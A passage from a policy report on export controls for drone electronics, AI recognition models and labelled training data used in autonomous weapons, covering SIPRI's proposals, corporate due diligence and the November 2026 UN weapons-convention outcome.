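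The American rules on military buyers apply whenever the exporter knows of a military buyer or use, even without an embargo. They cover national police and intelligence services as well as armed forces, and uses such as maintaining or producing a weapon, not only building a part into one. They apply to everything under American export rules for Russia and Belarus, but only to a list of lightly controlled goods for China and a few other countries. That list includes mass-market encryption products, the class of the older Jetson boards, but not goods classed as EAR99, such as the $25 camera board for robotics students. An American firm could need a licence to sell the Chinese army one of those Jetsons but not the camera, unless some other rule applied.

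Another American rule covers drones specifically. An exporter needs a licence for any item, however ordinary, if the exporter knows it will be used to make a drone with a range of 300 kilometres or more in one of a group of countries that includes China, Pakistan and much of the Middle East. This is close to what advocates of end-use control want, because the rule can cover a camera board without listing camera boards. It also depends on a fact that a supplier might learn, since a long-range drone factory is large and visible.

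Russia is the hardest test of these broad rules. American and European sanctions already restrict direct sales to Russia of nearly all the electronics in its drones, even when the seller knows of no military purpose. New American chips still reached the Geran-4 within six months, because the first buyer was in a country where the sale looked ordinary. A wider catch-all would face the same problem. A list entry that required a licence for sales to Hong Kong or Turkey would at least give an officer a chance to question that first sale, but officers would also have to review thousands of harmless ones. End-use controls also work only if governments use them, and governments have seldom used the EU's control on surveillance tools.

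End-use controls would probably achieve more against buyers who don't use intermediaries. An army under no sanctions can now order autopilots openly from a European distributor without obstacle. A wider rule would let officials ask what the army wants them for.

### SIPRI's proposals for models and training data

In his 2026 paper for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann suggests that states say publicly which uses of AI should trigger a control and which deserve especially strict treatment. One example is integration into fully autonomous weapons. Licensing officers already have such guidance for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, because treaties and export control regimes make clear when to refuse a licence.

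A company that sells small AI computers would find this trigger hard to apply. It might learn that its customer makes drones, but not whether the customer's software will wait for a person before attacking. The customer may not have decided, and could change the software later. A seller of recognition models knows more, including which objects the model finds and often who commissioned it. But a model that finds tanks can be used for last-stretch guidance as well as autonomous targeting. Governments could make the trigger easier to apply by covering any weapon that uses software to recognise targets. Suppliers of Ukraine's guided drones would then need licences too, which their governments would presumably grant.

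Brockmann also wants governments to explain when a model or data set is itself controlled. An exporter may have to treat a model as software, which is controlled if it meets the "specially designed" test, or as technology, which is controlled if it meets the "required" test. The munitions list has its own entries for both. Because governments interpret the tests differently, the same model could need a licence in one country and not in another.

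He proposes looking for signs of purpose at each stage of a model's development. Developers set the model's goals, collect and prepare training data, choose a learning method and classifiers (algorithms that sort inputs into categories), and then train the model, which sets its weights. Labelled training data can be especially revealing.

If a company labelled 50,000 drone images of artillery and armoured vehicles for an arms manufacturer, an official could reasonably call the collection "required" for a targeting system, because the labels, the contract and the camera angle all indicate a military purpose. A general collection of photographs of everyday objects would not meet that test, even if it included trucks. A collection of vehicles seen from above, sold to traffic planners and insurers, would be harder to classify because an arms company could buy it too. Brockmann accepts that controls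 cannot cover every widely useful product of this kind without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

Military training data may be easier to control than general models because it has few owners and almost no civilian market. A company that commissions this data has good reason to keep it private, so the public-domain exemption seldom applies. By contrast, thousands of people may have downloaded a general recognition model before anyone proposes controlling it. Military data also costs money to replace, and specialised data greatly improved accuracy in the long-range face recognition tests.

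An army at war has less need to import training data. OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, had collected about two million hours of footage by the end of 2024, and Russia films the same battles. Both sides also post footage that others can label. Controls on training data would therefore matter more to a country preparing for war than to one already fighting.

Controls on data and models would be as hard to enforce as those on other software, and some companies and university researchers don't realise they are exporters.

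Brockmann suggests that states add sensitive technologies such as face recognition to their control lists and extend military end-use controls to high-risk destinations and users where AI models might be diverted or contribute to grave violations of human rights or the laws of war. Governments could then act on evidence about a particular army without waiting for an embargo, but they would still have to identify the real buyer.

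### Checks by companies

Many of the parts in a targeting drone would stay outside even these wider controls. Human-rights due diligence can cover them because it applies to a company's whole business, not just to listed products. Under the UN's 2011 guiding principles on business and human rights, a company should identify the harms it may contribute to, act to prevent them, check whether its action works and report on it. For a maker of small AI computers, this could mean auditing distributors, refusing unexplained bulk orders and withdrawing technical support from a customer who builds weapons for an abusive army. The company can still withhold support and updates after the sale, when a licensing officer has little control over the goods.

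Companies sometimes restrict sales more than the law requires. In April 2022 DJI, the Chinese manufacturer of the Mavic drone, suspended business in Russia and Ukraine. Both armies kept getting its drones through other countries, so even a maker that stops selling directly has limited control over resale.

The guiding principles are voluntary, and a company that follows them may lose sales to one that doesn't. The EU has made some checks compulsory. Since December 2024, European companies that sell the goods Russia's arms industry most needs have had to assess the risk of diversion to Russia and take steps to reduce it. A broader 2024 EU directive requires very large companies to carry out human rights due diligence, but legislators have since narrowed and delayed it. It also focuses more on a company's suppliers than on how customers use its products. Neither rule affects the volunteers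 who publish autopilot software, who have no customers to check.

### What the UN conference decided in November 2026

Export rules on autonomous weapons would be easier to write if states agreed on which weapons are unacceptable. Governments have discussed this since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. The United Nations says an expert group's mandate from 2023 was to "consider and formulate" elements of a possible instrument. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, in time for the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva that November.

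Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the conference to open negotiations on a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the proposal changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the sequence of drafts fits news agencies' reports of the outcome.

| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
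|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate, with a 2028 deadline | A binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | Negotiate, or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed to understand |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument including prohibitions and restrictions |
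| Saturday, from 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument of undecided legal status |

The expert group will draft this instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons international humanitarian law (the laws of war) forbids and which ones states may merely regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The Swiss government called the conference's outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group must now draft an instrument and not just its elements,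 but any party can still block the result.

Most states want binding rules. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 at the conference, though JURIST reports that this figure includes states merely open to negotiating. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the coalition's worldwide count as 130 in favour and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. China was among those that expressed support or willingness, while Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. The summary is unclear about Europe, describing European and NATO states as open to a protocol but listing Britain, France and Germany among those resisting one.

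Russia argued that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It also raised procedural objections, and Løvold reports that its delegation said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering but said the Americans wanted a text everyone could accept. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for both countries' positions, that countries developing such weapons want fewer restrictions.

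### What a treaty would add to export law

A treaty on autonomous weapons could give licensing officers an agreed description of a prohibited use. Governments could then control unlisted goods for any destination if they were meant for such weapons, as they now do for chemical weapons. A treaty could also ban transfers directly, as the 1997 landmine convention does. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 forbids its parties to approve arms transfers that would break their other international agreements, so officials in any state that had joined both treaties would have to refuse the banned transfers. But it covers parts only when the shipment would let the buyer assemble a complete weapon. A kit for an armed drone might qualify, but a carton of autopilots probably would not.

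How much a ban would help depends on which weapons it covers. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, by design or in practice, and those whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was apparently looking for propane tanks, so Türk's wording might cover it, but a ban limited to weapons designed to target people might not. In a 2022 paper, China proposed a much narrower description that few existing drones would fit. The features it listed for an unacceptable weapon include that nobody can stop it once it starts and that it can learn and expand its abilities by itself.

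Under a treaty, sellers still could not tell whether a customer planned to break it, and a weapon's autonomy would still not be visible from the outside. Investigators at Zaporizhzhia could infer it only after the attack. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as supporters of a landmine ban did, but Russia, the United States and Israel would probably not join. Their companies could then lawfully supply parts that other countries refused to sell.

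States can also leave a treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the landmine convention in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared a Russian attack. The convention is a complete ban, the type that Scharre and Lamberth found most durable. Their finding may not hold for a weapon that a threatened country decides it needs.

### Listing the finished weapon

Wassenaar's members could list autonomous weapons as a separate class without waiting for a treaty. Their munitions list already covers drones specially designed for military use, whether a person or a program chooses the targets, so an arms company needs a licence to export them. A separate entry could still help members share information about sales of autonomous models and agree to treat them more strictly.

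Members would first have to agree on what the entry covers. Some naval guns can automatically select and fire at incoming missiles without a person confirming each shot, and Western countries have exported them for decades. An entry for every weapon with that ability would cover these guns, so drafters would need exceptions. Russia could also block the entry, though the EU or a smaller coalition could adopt its own.

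The main objection is that a manufacturer can export a remotely piloted drone and add autonomy later with a software update. Wassenaar's munitions list partly addresses this because it also covers software specially designed for listed weapons and software that lets unlisted equipment perform a listed weapon's functions, so a company would usually need another licence to send the update abroad.

Governments have more influence over a buyer that still depends on the maker. Israel sold its Harpy radar-attack drones to China in the 1990s. When China sent the drones back for work about a decade later, the United States objected, and Israel returned them without an upgrade. A buyer that writes its own targeting software doesn't need to send anything back. Russia assembled the Zaporizhzhia drone itself, so an export-control entry for finished autonomous weapons would not have covered the drone.
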